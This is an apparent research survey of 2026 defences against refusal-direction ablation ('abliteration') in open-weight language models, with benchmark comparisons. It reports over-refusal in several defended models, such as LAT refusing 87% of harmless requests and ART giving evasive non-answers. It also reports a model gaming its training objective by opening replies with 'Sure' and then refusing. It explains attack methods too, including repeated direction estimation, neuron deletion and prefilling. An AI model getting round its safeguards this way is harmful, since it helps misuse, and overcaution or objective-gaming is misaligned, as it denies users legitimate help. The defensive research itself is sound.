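To test for redundancy, Coalson and Hong removed the fail-closed Llama-3's ten training directions cumulatively, from the first alone to all ten together. Attack success rose from 0% to 1%. In a model trained by removing only the newest direction, it rose to 97%. That model also had several directions that could induce refusal when added, so a model can have several refusal directions without redundancy.

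The 1% is limited evidence of robustness, because the model was trained to refuse with these same ten directions missing. Searching the finished model for new directions is a harder test. Coalson and Hong found that no attacks succeeded when they removed a newly computed difference in means, but 17.0% succeeded when they removed a single direction found by gradient descent.

Fail-closed training still resisted these attacks best. Over four models and both kinds of direction, ablation succeeded against it 2.5% of the time on average, compared with 5.5% to 22.4% for the other defences. But each attack removed only one direction. An attacker with the weights could repeat the search, as the training method does, and remove several new directions together.

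The model also seems to have fewer than ten working directions. Adding any one of three directions to the activations cut the share of harmless requests that Llama-3 answered to below 10%, and two others cut it to below 80%. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds push refusal into nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions can't find. That could make the model harder to attack, or this kind of search could just be missing the weak point.

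The AutoDAN and PAIR jailbreaks weakened the first two of the five active directions by more than half and the other three by 25% to 45%, while GCG weakened all five by 10% to 15%. Some of the refusal signal therefore remained under every attack, which is consistent with the low success rates.

Coalson and Hong also tried deleting neurons that were important for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. In three of the four original models, this raised attack success to at least 85% while accuracy on general tests fell by less than 8%. In the fail-closed models, accuracy fell by about 19% before attack success passed 85%. An attacker could still break these models this way, but would end up with a less capable model. Coalson and Hong did not test fine-tuning or reasoning models, whose refusals may work differently.

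### Stable rank and varied refusal openings

Fail-closed training is designed to change the structure of refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that even the first word of the training refusals affects this structure.

The argument uses stable rank, which measures how evenly a matrix is spread over different directions:

sr(M) = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

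The σs are the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. Each measures how far the rows together extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give (100 + 1 + 1)/100 = 1.02, so the rows lie almost entirely along one direction, although they span three. Values of 6, 5 and 4 give (36 + 25 + 16)/36 ≈ 2.14.

For refusal, each row of the matrix is the activation on one harmful request minus the average activation on harmless requests. The average of the rows is the difference in means. If the stable rank is close to 1, the rows are nearly parallel, and ablating that one direction removes most of every row. If it is higher, more is left over. (Applied to Abbas and colleagues' figures for Llama-2, the same measure gives about 2.0 for the original model and 1.9 after LAT.)

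Labunets traces a low stable rank back to the training signal. At the last layer, the gradient on the activation for a harmful request is

g = −w_r + Wp

Here w_r is the output vector of r, the first token of the training refusal. Wp is the average of all tokens' output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities for them. Training pushes the activation against this gradient and so towards w_r. If every refusal starts with the same token, training pushes the activations for every request in the same direction.

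A short lemma makes this precise for the targets themselves. Take a matrix with one row per training example and one column per token, and put a 1 in each row under that example's first token. Its stable rank is

1 / (share of the most common first token)

If all refusals start with the same token, this is 1. With four openings used equally often it is 4, but if one of the four accounts for 70% of refusals, it is only 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. Adding a few rare openings therefore achieves little. Openings also count as different only if their first tokens differ. For example, the two openings that Llama-2-7B-Chat used for 96.1% of its refusals both start with "I", so training data with the same pattern would have a stable rank of at most 1.04.

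It is harder to show that this carries over to earlier layers, where attackers usually look for the refusal direction. Labunets proves that if one linear map describes what a layer does to all the gradients, the map can change their stable rank by a factor of at most κ², where κ is its condition number, the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any vector. This guarantee weakens quickly over several layers. With κ = 3, it allows a ninefold change across one layer and about a 59,000-fold change across five. Labunets therefore also fits approximate maps to measured gradients. The resulting bounds are tighter, but they describe the examples used for fitting and don't by themselves predict results for new ones.

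The experiments used an OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters. Training on the first refusal token changed the model's activations in ways that partly matched its refusal direction. More varied refusal openings were associated with a higher stable rank and less effective difference-in-means ablation attacks. This also held when Labunets fine-tuned the model on synthetic refusals. The defence would take very little work, since a developer would only have to rewrite the beginnings of some training examples.

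It is too early to rely on this defense. The evidence comes from one small model, and an attacker can use methods other than the difference in means or target more than one direction. Stable rank is also an indirect measure of how many directions refusal depends on. Harmful requests differ in topic as well as in how strongly they trigger refusal, so the rows can spread out while refusal still depends on a single direction.

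### Three training methods compared

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared the effects of three training methods on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Supervised training showed the model good replies to imitate. Reasoning-augmented training preceded each decision with written reasoning about whether the request is safe. Preference training used ORPO, which teaches a model to favour a chosen reply over a rejected one.

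They had three goals: refusal should not depend on a few components, steering the model towards safety should leave its other abilities intact, and developers should be able to correct its safety behaviour with small, local edits.

The table shows attack success on two sets of harmful prompts, and refusals of XSTest's harmless requests.

| | WildJailbreak success | StrongREJECT success | XSTest refused |
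|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
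| Qwen3-8B, preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Preference training blocked the most attacks, and reasoning-augmented training led to the fewest refusals of harmless requests on Gemma and Qwen. The comparison is slightly less controlled than the researchers suggest, because the supervised and reasoning-augmented models trained on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, while the preference method used 11,179 prompts built from the safety dataset. Some of preference training's advantage could come from the additional safety examples.

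In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented training. To find out which components influenced refusal, Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measured how refusal changed. In Llama with supervised training, a single attention head near the end of the network had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. In Gemma with preference training, the effects were spread quite evenly over the tested components.

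That Gemma model comes closest to distributed refusal, but it refused 31.2% of XSTest's harmless requests. Steering it away from refusal along its refusal direction lowered this to 20.4% with little increase in attack success. A more local edit, to one attention head, made over-refusal worse. In Gemma with supervised training, editing one head barely reduced attack success, apparently because other components compensated.

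Llama did not keep its abilities when steered. Moderate steering reduced its accuracy on 200 MMLU questions to 0% in the versions given supervised or preference training and to 4% in the version given reasoning-augmented training. Without steering, it scored only 28.5% to 35.5%, while guessing would give about 25%. Gemma kept its scores under steering, and its reasoning-augmented version was the easiest of its three to make safer by steering, though writing out the reasoning requires more computation for every reply.

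Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern a trilemma because none of the methods gave all three properties. But results from nine models can't show that the properties are incompatible, and the researchers did not combine reasoning with preference training. Correctability is also in tension with robustness, because if a small edit lets a developer correct a model's refusals, a similar edit may let an attacker remove them. A company that keeps its weights private can have correctable refusals without letting outsiders edit them, but the developer of an open-weight model may have to give up some correctability to get robustness.

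### Changing how models represent moral concepts

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, worked on the moral concepts that a model might use to recognise harm, rather than on refusals themselves. They started from prototype theory in psychology, which holds that people categorise a new case by comparing it with central examples, so a robin seems a more typical bird than a penguin. This may be why people can recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. In 23 language models, they found that internal representations often failed to separate opposed moral categories or to reflect how typical a case was of its category. Neither larger models nor later stages of alignment training fixed this.

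Their method, representational similarity optimisation, trains the model's internal representations to match the categories in human moral judgements, without training the model on any replies. For comparison, they also trained models on outputs in the standard way, using the same 251,334 human annotations. Standard training taught the models to give the intended moral judgements, but it hardly changed their internal categories and made the models more vulnerable to attacks. Training the representations improved the stated judgements less, but it made models of several sizes more robust across a range of benchmarks and attacks.

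This is good evidence that a model can learn the right answers without learning a robust concept behind them, but it bears mainly on attacks that disguise a harmful request. Ablation works differently. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the model stopped refusing while its moral judgements hardly changed. Better moral categories would not protect an open-weight model if its refusals still depended on a direction that an attacker could remove.

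## 2026: making the refusal direction hard to find

An attacker has to estimate a refusal direction before removing it. ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed training teach the model to refuse even after the direction has been removed. In the second half of 2026, several researchers instead tried to make the attacker's estimate wrong, so that the attacker removes the wrong direction and the model still refuses.

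The usual estimate of the refusal direction, the difference in means, is easy to distort. It depends on average activations over a set of prompts, so anything that shifts the activations on harmful requests also shifts the estimate, even if it has nothing to do with refusal.

Hiding the refusal direction helps only if the attacker can't get the original model, because anyone with the undefended weights can ablate the direction from those instead. These defences therefore suit developers who are about to release a model for the first time. The models in the experiments, such as Llama-3, are stand-ins for unreleased models, since anyone can already download them without the defence.

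### A decoy that grows with the refusal signal

In *Decoy Direction Optimization* (DDO), Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) hide refusal behind a larger, unrelated signal. The signal comes from the MLP, which consists of thousands of units called neurons. In most current models, a neuron measures its input along two stored vectors, passes one measurement through a gate, and multiplies the result by the other. It then adds a third stored vector to the residual stream in proportion to the product. DDO takes over neurons that normally contribute little. On Llama-3-8B it uses only nine, one in each layer from 6 to 14.

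Both input vectors of such a neuron become copies of the refusal direction r̂, one of them scaled by β. The output vector becomes a decoy direction u at right angles to r̂. If the neuron's input has a component a along r̂, the neuron adds

s · βa² · σ(βa) · u

to the residual stream. Here s sets the size of the decoy, β sets how sharply the gate opens, and σ, as before, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the toy example from the start of this report, harmful requests have a component of 3 along the refusal direction and harmless ones have 1. With β = s = 1, the harmful requests get a decoy of 9 × 0.95 ≈ 8.6 and the harmless ones get about 0.7. The two groups now differ by 2 along the refusal direction and by 7.8 along the decoy, so the difference in means points mostly at the decoy.

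The neurons must be at or before the layers that refusal depends on. When the researchers put decoys inside those layers in Gemma-2-9B, its refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 93% to 68%, even without an attack.

Training adjusts only the decoy directions, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, while an automatic search picks β and s. The loss has four terms:

loss = refusal + retention + λ · confusion + first token

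The refusal term is low when the model gives a high probability to refusals of harmful requests. The retention term is the KL divergence from the original model on harmless prompts. The confusion term measures how much a simulated attack changes the current model's output, so it is low when ablation has little effect. The first-token term requires the most likely refusal opening to score at least as high as the most likely agreeable one.

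Without the first-token term, the model learned to satisfy the training objective in an unintended way, by starting replies with "Sure" and turning them into refusals mid-sentence. Ablation then succeeded 41.8% of the time. With the term, refusal again depends on the first token, the weakness that prefilling exploits. The main tests of DDO don't include prefilling.

### What the overlap bounds guarantee

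Muhamed and colleagues also prove limits on how closely an attacker's estimate can match refusal. Suppose refusal depends on some set of directions, the refusal subspace. The attacker collects differences between harmful and harmless activations as the columns of a matrix C and removes the k directions along which C is largest. The ordinary difference in means is the case with one column and k = 1. The overlap between the removed directions and the refusal subspace is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they share a direction. Theorem 1 states that

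overlap ≤ (size of the refusal part of C) / σₖ(C)

where σₖ is the k-th largest singular value. Theorem 2 applies this to decoys by splitting C into UA + S. The columns of U are the decoy directions, A records how strongly each decoy appears in each column of C, and S is everything else. Write ρ for the size of S and ρ_R for the size of its refusal part. If the decoy directions are at right angles to one another and to the whole refusal subspace, and σₖ(A) is larger than ρ, then

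overlap ≤ ρ_R / (σₖ(A) − ρ)

An estimate made of 1 part refusal and 3 parts decoy has length √(1 + 9) = √10, so its overlap with refusal is 1/√10 ≈ 0.316, and the squared overlap is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. Theorem 1 gives this exact value, while Theorem 2 gives a valid but loose upper bound of 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

Corollary 3 concerns an attacker who removes several directions. If the total strength of the decoys, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared singular values of A, is at most B, then σₖ(A) is at most B/√k. It reaches that value when k decoys share the strength equally. With B = 6, a single decoy has strength 6, while four equal decoys have strength 3 each. If ρ and ρ_R are both 1, the bound against an attacker who removes one direction is 0.2 for the single decoy and 0.5 for the four. But the single decoy gives no guarantee against an attacker who removes four directions, because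 σ₄(A) is 0.

The experiments only partly match this. Removing one direction succeeded 10% of the time with one decoy neuron per layer and 27% with four, as the corollary suggests, but only 14% with eight. Removing 16 directions succeeded 5% of the time with one neuron and 2% with more, a small difference.

The assumption about right angles is an idealisation, because DDO keeps each decoy at right angles only to the one refusal direction it has estimated. If refusal uses other directions, a decoy may overlap with them. The bounds also apply to one fixed matrix C. An attacker who removes a direction and measures again gets a new matrix, in which the decoy may be much weaker. Muhamed and colleagues say that their result does not guarantee protection against repeated estimation.

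Even for a fixed estimate, ablation can remove most of the refusal signal when the overlap is small. Ablating a difference in means always makes the average harmful and average harmless activations identical where the attacker measured them, with or without a decoy. Suppose harmless requests are at (0, 0) and a typical harmful request is at (1, 3), where the first coordinate is refusal and the second is the decoy. Ablation subtracts all of (1, 3) and leaves no refusal, although the squared overlap with the refusal direction is only 0.1.

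The curved gate may explain why the defence works. A request with half the average refusal signal gets roughly a quarter of the decoy and sits at (0.5, 0.75). Ablation subtracts (0.275, 0.825), so 0.225 of the refusal component survives. If the decoy grew in proportion to refusal, the request would sit at (0.5, 1.5) and ablation would remove the whole refusal component. The curve can't fully explain the result, because when a request has a stronger signal than average, ablation subtracts more than its refusal component. Two experiments fit this reading. Ablation still succeeded 92% of the time with a proportional decoy, and 72.3% of the time with gated decoys in random directions, even though these were also at right angles to r̂. Most of the protection came from training the decoys against the simulated attack, which the theorems don't cover.

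### How well the decoys worked

The table shows the success of direction ablation and the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the models answered.

| | Ablation, no defence | Ablation, DDO | XSTest answered, no defence | XSTest answered, DDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1% | 1.8% | 94.8% | 91.6% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9% | 5.0% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 8.0% | 94.8% | 100% |
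| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 83.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3% | 0.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0% | 2.0% | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The Mistral result calls for some caution because the defended model may often be giving evasive or useless replies that the judges score as safe. With no attack, DDO cut the share of harmful requests that Mistral refused in recognisable words from 58% to 18%, yet on another set of requests the judges counted far fewer harmful answers than without DDO.

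On Llama-3-8B, DDO also reduced the success of an automated search for damaging weight edits from 88.7% to 18%. GCG's success fell from 27.7% to 1.7%, but PAIR still succeeded 37.5% of the time. One training run takes about two minutes on a single GPU, while the trained defences in the comparison took 1 to 15 hours. Choosing the settings took 30 runs per model, so the total time is closer to an hour.

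An attacker who estimates the direction again after each removal does much better. Over eight rounds, the success rate on Llama-3-8B reached 65%, even against a version of DDO with more varied decoys, designed for this kind of attack. Trained defences did about as badly, with success rates of 58% against representation bending, the best of them, and 75% against circuit breakers. The attack also reduced the model's quality. After eight rounds, the defended model scored 5.82 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.89 for the original model before any attack. But the attack needed no training and no access beyond the weights.

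### INSEP: removing the difference that attackers measure

DDO adds a large difference between harmful and harmless requests. INSEP, which Brugere and colleagues published in November 2026, takes a difference away. It measures how far apart the two groups are along the difference in means:

separability = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average components of harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. If the averages are 4 apart and both variances are 1, the separability is 16/2 = 8. If the averages are 0.5 apart, it is 0.25/2 = 0.125. Training can also lower the ratio by spreading the groups out. With the averages still 4 apart, variances of 16 would give 0.5. In Llama-3.2-1B, at the layer the researchers examined, the gap between the averages fell from 2.13 to 0.09 and the standard deviation rose from 0.39 to 1.33. Shrinking every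 activation by the same factor wouldn't lower the ratio, because it would divide the top and bottom by the same amount.

Training on average prompts could leave some harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart, so at each step the software draws 128 prompts of each kind and trains on the 64 of each that are most separable. To find them, it rescales the activations to even out their spread and picks the axis along which harmful prompts lie furthest from the harmless average. It has to choose a single axis before selecting the prompts because, with more dimensions than prompts, some direction will separate any batch perfectly.

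The best subset along that axis is always a run of neighbouring values, since skipping a value adds spread faster than it adds distance. Each group therefore has only 65 candidate runs, rather than about 10³⁷ subsets, which leaves 65² = 4,225 pairs to compare. The selection helps somewhat. On Qwen2.5-7B, the harm score under ablation (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.05 with selected prompts and 0.11 with random ones.

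A model could make the groups inseparable by forgetting the difference between harmful and harmless requests, and it would then stop refusing. The full loss guards against this:

loss = λ_d · (separability / original separability) + λ_r · refusals + λ_c · answers + λ_p · prefilled refusals

The refusal and answer terms train the model to reproduce the original model's responses, excluding requests where those responses were wrong. The last term trains the model to refuse even after an agreeable opening, as the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues do. Removing the separability term raised the harm score under ablation from 0.05 to 0.38. Without the answer term, the harm score was lower still, but only 59% of replies were coherent.

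INSEP removes the separation between harmful and harmless requests along the difference in means, but not along every direction. In Llama-3.2-1B, a harmful request lay further along the difference in means than a harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% of the time afterwards, which is about chance. Another direction, found by a linear classifier, still separated the groups 99.9% of the time after training. Ablating it did about as much damage as ablating the difference in means, with harm scores of 0.036 and 0.032. The same kind of direction already separates the groups at the first layer of the undefended model, before the model has done much processing, so it probably tracks what a request is about and not whether to refuse it. A direction that predicts harmfulness may therefore not be enough for an attacker, who needs one that controls refusal.

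This also avoids the problem with decoys described above. Ablation makes the group averages equal, but under INSEP they are already nearly equal, so ablation has little to remove. The attacker's estimate of the refusal direction is also partly noise. Estimates from separate sets of prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with one another in the original model and around 0.8 in the defended ones.

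INSEP protects less well at token positions it wasn't trained on. It normally reduces separability at the last token of the prompt. An attacker who could choose among the last five tokens reached a harm score of 0.33 on Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training at all five positions lowered the score to 0.13 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

Brugere and colleagues list other limits. Most of their attacks estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data, although a test with separate prompts gave an equally low harm score. They did not test an attacker who optimises a direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues do. INSEP reduces separability along one direction at a time, and Brugere and colleagues have not tested reducing it along several together. They expect nonlinear attacks in future and call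 the method "not an impossibility result against every attacker". INSEP also does not protect against fine-tuning. After 100 steps on harmful data, the harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without a defence.

### Aliases and bait

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, renames the refusal signal instead of drowning it out. The method, AMRA, edits the matrices that write to the residual stream, so that whatever they would have written along the refusal direction goes along a random vector, the alias. It then corrects the later matrices that read from the stream, so that they respond to the alias as they used to respond to refusal. For one refusal direction r̂ and alias a, the edit to a writing matrix W is

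W′ = W + (a − r̂)r̂ᵀW

An output of 3r̂ becomes 3a, and outputs at right angles to r̂ don't change.

Truong tested one attack, ordinary direction ablation, and reported a refusal score that is higher when the model leans more towards refusing. On Llama-3-8B, the score after ablation was 7.85 with AMRA and 5.69 without it. On Gemma-2-9B, AMRA raised the score from −16.0 to −1.3, which is still negative, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 56.2% to 33.6%. Brugere and colleagues compared defences and found that only 54% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies were coherent with AMRA.

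An alias is still a direction, so an attacker can look for it in the defended model. Muhamed and colleagues tried a similar defense, a fixed rotation of the refusal direction, and ablation succeeded 68% of the time once the attacker measured the direction again. Truong acknowledges that AMRA makes the direction harder to find but doesn't make refusal itself stronger.

*Bait-and-Recover* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that an attacker takes measurements at particular layers. A small adapter at one layer distorts the activations, which makes harmful and harmless requests harder to separate. A second adapter at the next layer repairs the distortion, so the rest of the model receives nearly normal input. If both adapters were trained on the same loss, the easiest solution would be to do nothing, since undistorted activations need no repair. The training therefore updates the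 first adapter only from the terms that reward distortion and the second only from the term that rewards repair. The developer merges both adapters into the model's weights before release.

The researchers ran an automated search for weight edits that remove refusal without changing ordinary behaviour much. Averaged over four models, the lowest refusal rate the search reached was 16.25% without the defence and 71.75% with it. When the search was allowed to change ordinary behaviour more, it lowered the defended models' refusal rate to 54%. Knowledge scores barely changed.

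In some cases the defence made things worse, which the averages don't show. Under the tightest limit in the main results, the search lowered refusals only to 97% in the undefended Qwen3-4B, but to 78% in the defended version. Gao and colleagues tested only attackers who use the difference in means, and they make no claim about fine-tuning.

### Wrong answers once refusal has gone

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) assumes that the attacker will succeed. It aims to make the model unreliable afterwards, so that it answers a dangerous request fluently but gets something essential wrong. Russinovich compares this to older deceptions in computer security, such as decoy documents left for intruders to steal.

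Training simulates ablation inside the model and teaches the ablated model to give false answers. Two other loss terms, computed without ablation, preserve the original refusals and ordinary behaviour. In a second stage, the ablated model generates many answers, and preference training favours the flawed ones over the usable ones.

An experiment with a harmless marker phrase shows that training can tie a behaviour to the attack in this way. Russinovich taught Qwen3-14B to write the phrase in response to certain prompts. With training under simulated ablation, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies before a real attack and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training and the same safeguards, it appeared in 78.31% before and 0.14% after.

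The full method met its targets on seven of eight models. On those seven, 51% to 90% of the answers to hazardous chemical and biological requests contained a flaw that would make the procedure fail. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. The usual attack success rate would not show this, because it counts a confident wrong answer as a success for the attacker.

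The models still contained correct information, and attackers could sometimes extract it by comparing many answers. With 64 answers per request, they could reconstruct a complete correct procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3-14B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B, though each figure is based on only 24 requests. The method does not claim to handle attackers who have an outside source of correct information, and it does not protect against ordinary jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged.

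False answers can also be dangerous, because a wrong step in a hazardous procedure can make it more hazardous. Russinovich found a possible increase in hazard in 6.9% of the defended models' outputs, compared with 1.3% of the outputs in which undefended models had made mistakes. People who download a modified model for innocent reasons could also receive confident falsehoods without knowing why.

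### Does raising the cost of an attack help?

None of these methods stops a persistent attacker. Repeated estimation gets past DDO about two thirds of the time, and fine-tuning undoes INSEP. An attacker also needs to succeed only once per model, because one skilled person can upload the modified weights for anyone to download.

Muhamed and colleagues reply that low-effort attacks are the most common. They describe DDO as a "cost-raising hardening layer" and cite an audit that found more than 8,600 modified models in public repositories, over half of them packaged for use on home computers. Gao and colleagues report that community members had used one automated tool to make over 3,000 models by May 2026. Using such tools takes little expertise, so many users would not know how to remove refusals if the tools stopped working.

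But easy tools are enough to break a model that has no defence, so their popularity in these numbers doesn't show that people would give up if the tools failed. Someone could also automate repeated estimation, which would make the attack that reached 65% about as easy to run as today's tools. Users who couldn't break a defended model might switch to an undefended one of similar ability.

The reply is more convincing for models that few skilled people care about, since perhaps no one will bother to do the harder work. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting platforms could apply DDO to the many variants that users upload. That would help only where the unprotected version isn't available elsewhere, also a condition of their threat model.

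Russinovich notes that versions without refusals appear within days of almost every popular release. For a popular model, the useful measure of a defense is how long it delays those versions. The experiments measure how often attacks succeed after a fixed amount of effort, so they don't show whether the delay would be a day or a year.

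## 2026: comparing the defences under the same attacks

Most of the results so far come from the people who built the defence being tested, who also chose the models, the attacks and the judge. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier defences against abliteration and found that no paper had tested its method against more than one abliteration attack or compared it with more than four other defences. In November 2026 they published a much larger comparison in the paper that introduced INSEP.

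The comparison covers seven defences trained on eight open chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters: INSEP, rerouting, targeted LAT, ReFAT, AMRA, ART and Booster, which was built to resist harmful fine-tuning. Four of the five attacks edit the weights. Ordinary direction ablation removes a single direction. Affine concept editing (ACE) removes the same direction but adds an offset computed from harmless requests. SOM ablation, named after the self-organising map it uses, removes a set of directions fitted to different groups of harmful requests. Heretic is a public tool that searches automatically for the most effective edit. The fifth attack is prefilling.

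The group trained each defence three times per model and ran each of the first three attacks with three separate samples of prompts. This gave 33 harm measurements for every defence on every model. A classifier scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful).

### The composite score

The ranking uses a score that combines harm with three other properties of a model's replies and its general knowledge:

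composite = (1 − mean harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. Only the lowest of the three behaviour measures counts, so a low refusal rate can't offset incoherent replies.

On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP's harm scores under the five attacks were 0.056, 0.052, 0.076, 0.171 and 0.022, which average 0.0754. All its replies were coherent and 99.5% were direct, but it refused 6.4% of harmless requests that sound risky, so its lowest behaviour measure was 0.936. Its MMLU score did not fall, so the last factor in the composite is 1, and the composite is (1 − 0.0754) × 0.936 × 1 ≈ 0.865. The undefended model had a mean harm score of 0.504 and a composite of 0.470.

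The table gives averages over the eight models, though AMRA could not run on one of them. The last column gives the harm from whichever attack worked best instead of the mean harm, which is closer to what someone with the weights would achieve.

| | Mean harm | Composite, average attack | Composite, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
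| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| No defence | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the highest average composite score on all eight models. Each of the other defences scored lower than the undefended model in at least one case. INSEP's score also fell only a little when the attacker could pick the best attack, while LAT's fell by more than half.

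INSEP had weak spots too. Its composite on Mistral-7B was only 0.629, and on Phi-4 it refused about 22% of the harmless requests.

### Low harm from broken models

AMRA had the second-lowest mean harm in the table and the lowest composite score. On Gemma-2-2B, harm was at most 0.009 under every attack, but only 17% of the model's replies addressed the question. Rerouting reduced harm on Mistral-7B to about 0.01, but 38% of the model's replies were incoherent.

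LAT on Llama-3.2-1B is the most extreme case. It had the lowest mean harm of any defence on that model, 0.003, because it refused almost everything, including 87% of the harmless requests. Its MMLU score also dropped by a third. Its composite score is 0.997 × 0.132 × 0.66 ≈ 0.087, compared with 0.376 for the undefended model.

### How far the ranking can be trusted

INSEP's developers designed this test, including the formula for the composite. They ran the rival methods at their published default settings where they could, and rebuilt ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the papers because no code was available.

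The default settings hurt rerouting. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained with rerouting had a harm score of 0.797 under ablation, compared with 0.801 for the undefended model. The two models' scores were similarly close under the other attacks, so the training had probably hardly changed the model. Brugere and colleagues then tried about 100 settings for each of five methods on Qwen2.5-7B. The best rerouting model they reported reached a composite score of 0.763, up from 0.459, while AMRA reached 0.743 and ART 0.730. One tuned INSEP model reached 0.949.

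This narrows the gap, but the tuned rerouting model is less impressive than its average. Its harm was below 0.04 under four attacks and 0.824 under ordinary ablation. The search had measured harm only under ACE and prefilling, so it had no reason to avoid settings that left a model open to ablation. (These figures come from one training run each.)

INSEP also trains on prefilled refusals, and prefilling is one of the five attacks. According to the paper's main text, no other method in the test does this, although an appendix notes that ART trains on harmful openings too. Leaving the prefilling attack out of the average barely changes the result. INSEP's mean composite score becomes 0.789 and ART's 0.540, though ART is very slightly ahead on Mistral.

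That check doesn't fully remove INSEP's advantage, because the prefilling term also helps against the other attacks. When the group retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B without that term, harm under ablation rose from 0.052 to 0.270 and the composite fell from 0.878 to 0.774. That is still well above the composite any rival reached on that model at its default settings.

The comparison leaves out DeepRefusal, fail-closed training and DDO, which appeared after the tests had run. It also leaves out fine-tuning, on the grounds that it affects the defences too similarly to distinguish them. In the 100-step test that removed INSEP's protection, all seven defended models had harm scores within 0.07 of the undefended model's, and four were worse.

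### Fine-tuning defences under simpler edits

Some defences do target fine-tuning. Because fine-tuning is such a powerful attack, a model trained to survive it might also survive weaker ones. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, released in May, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested this with two methods, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still prefers refusals afterwards. SEAM trains the model so that weight changes that would improve its harmful answers also damage its ordinary ones.

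Abliteration involves no fine-tuning, so it never triggers SEAM's trap. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmful requests.

| | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, abliteration | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, abliteration | MMLU, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% | 68.0 |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% | 63.0 |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% | 47.4 |

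SEAM gave almost no protection. TAR gave some, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score by 20 points, so part of the drop in harmful answers may be because the model is weaker.

These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it. Kuo and colleagues also tested a single version, which they chose using separate requests. It succeeded on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests against SEAM, compared with 6% and 30% against TAR. How well TAR protects a model is unclear, because the paper gives both 33% and 77% on a third set, HarmBench, for what appears to be the same full search.

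### Abliteration-resistant tuning

The same paper proposes abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which can stand alone or follow another defence. During training, the software computes the difference in means at every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It makes that edit, and then measures

ablation loss = −log(CE(harmful answer, edited model) + ε)

where CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, and ε is a small constant. CE is high when the edited model finds the harmful answer unlikely, so lowering this loss means raising CE. If CE goes from 1 to 4, the loss falls from about 0 to −1.39. Getting the same reduction again would require a CE of 16, so the reward for pushing harder shrinks quickly. The software computes the gradient on the edited weights but applies it to the unedited ones, which are the ones the developer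 will release. A second loss keeps safe replies likely without the edit.

ReFAT trains the model to refuse while its refusal direction is missing. ART's ablation loss only makes harmful answers unlikely and doesn't specify what should replace them. This may explain why Brugere and colleagues' ART version of Llama-3.2-1B often responded to harmful requests by saying that it wasn't sure what the user meant but was happy to help. When they followed up on 163 such replies, the model never gave a harmful answer, and in 159 cases it repeated the same sentence. It was also evasive with a user who only wanted a controversial headline for a blog.

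ART lowers the risk from abliteration, but much of it remains. On Gemma-3-1B, ART cut abliteration's success rate on BeaverTails requests from 93% to 49%, but adding a prefilled opening raised it to 67%. The model also refused 11% of ordinary instructions, up from none.

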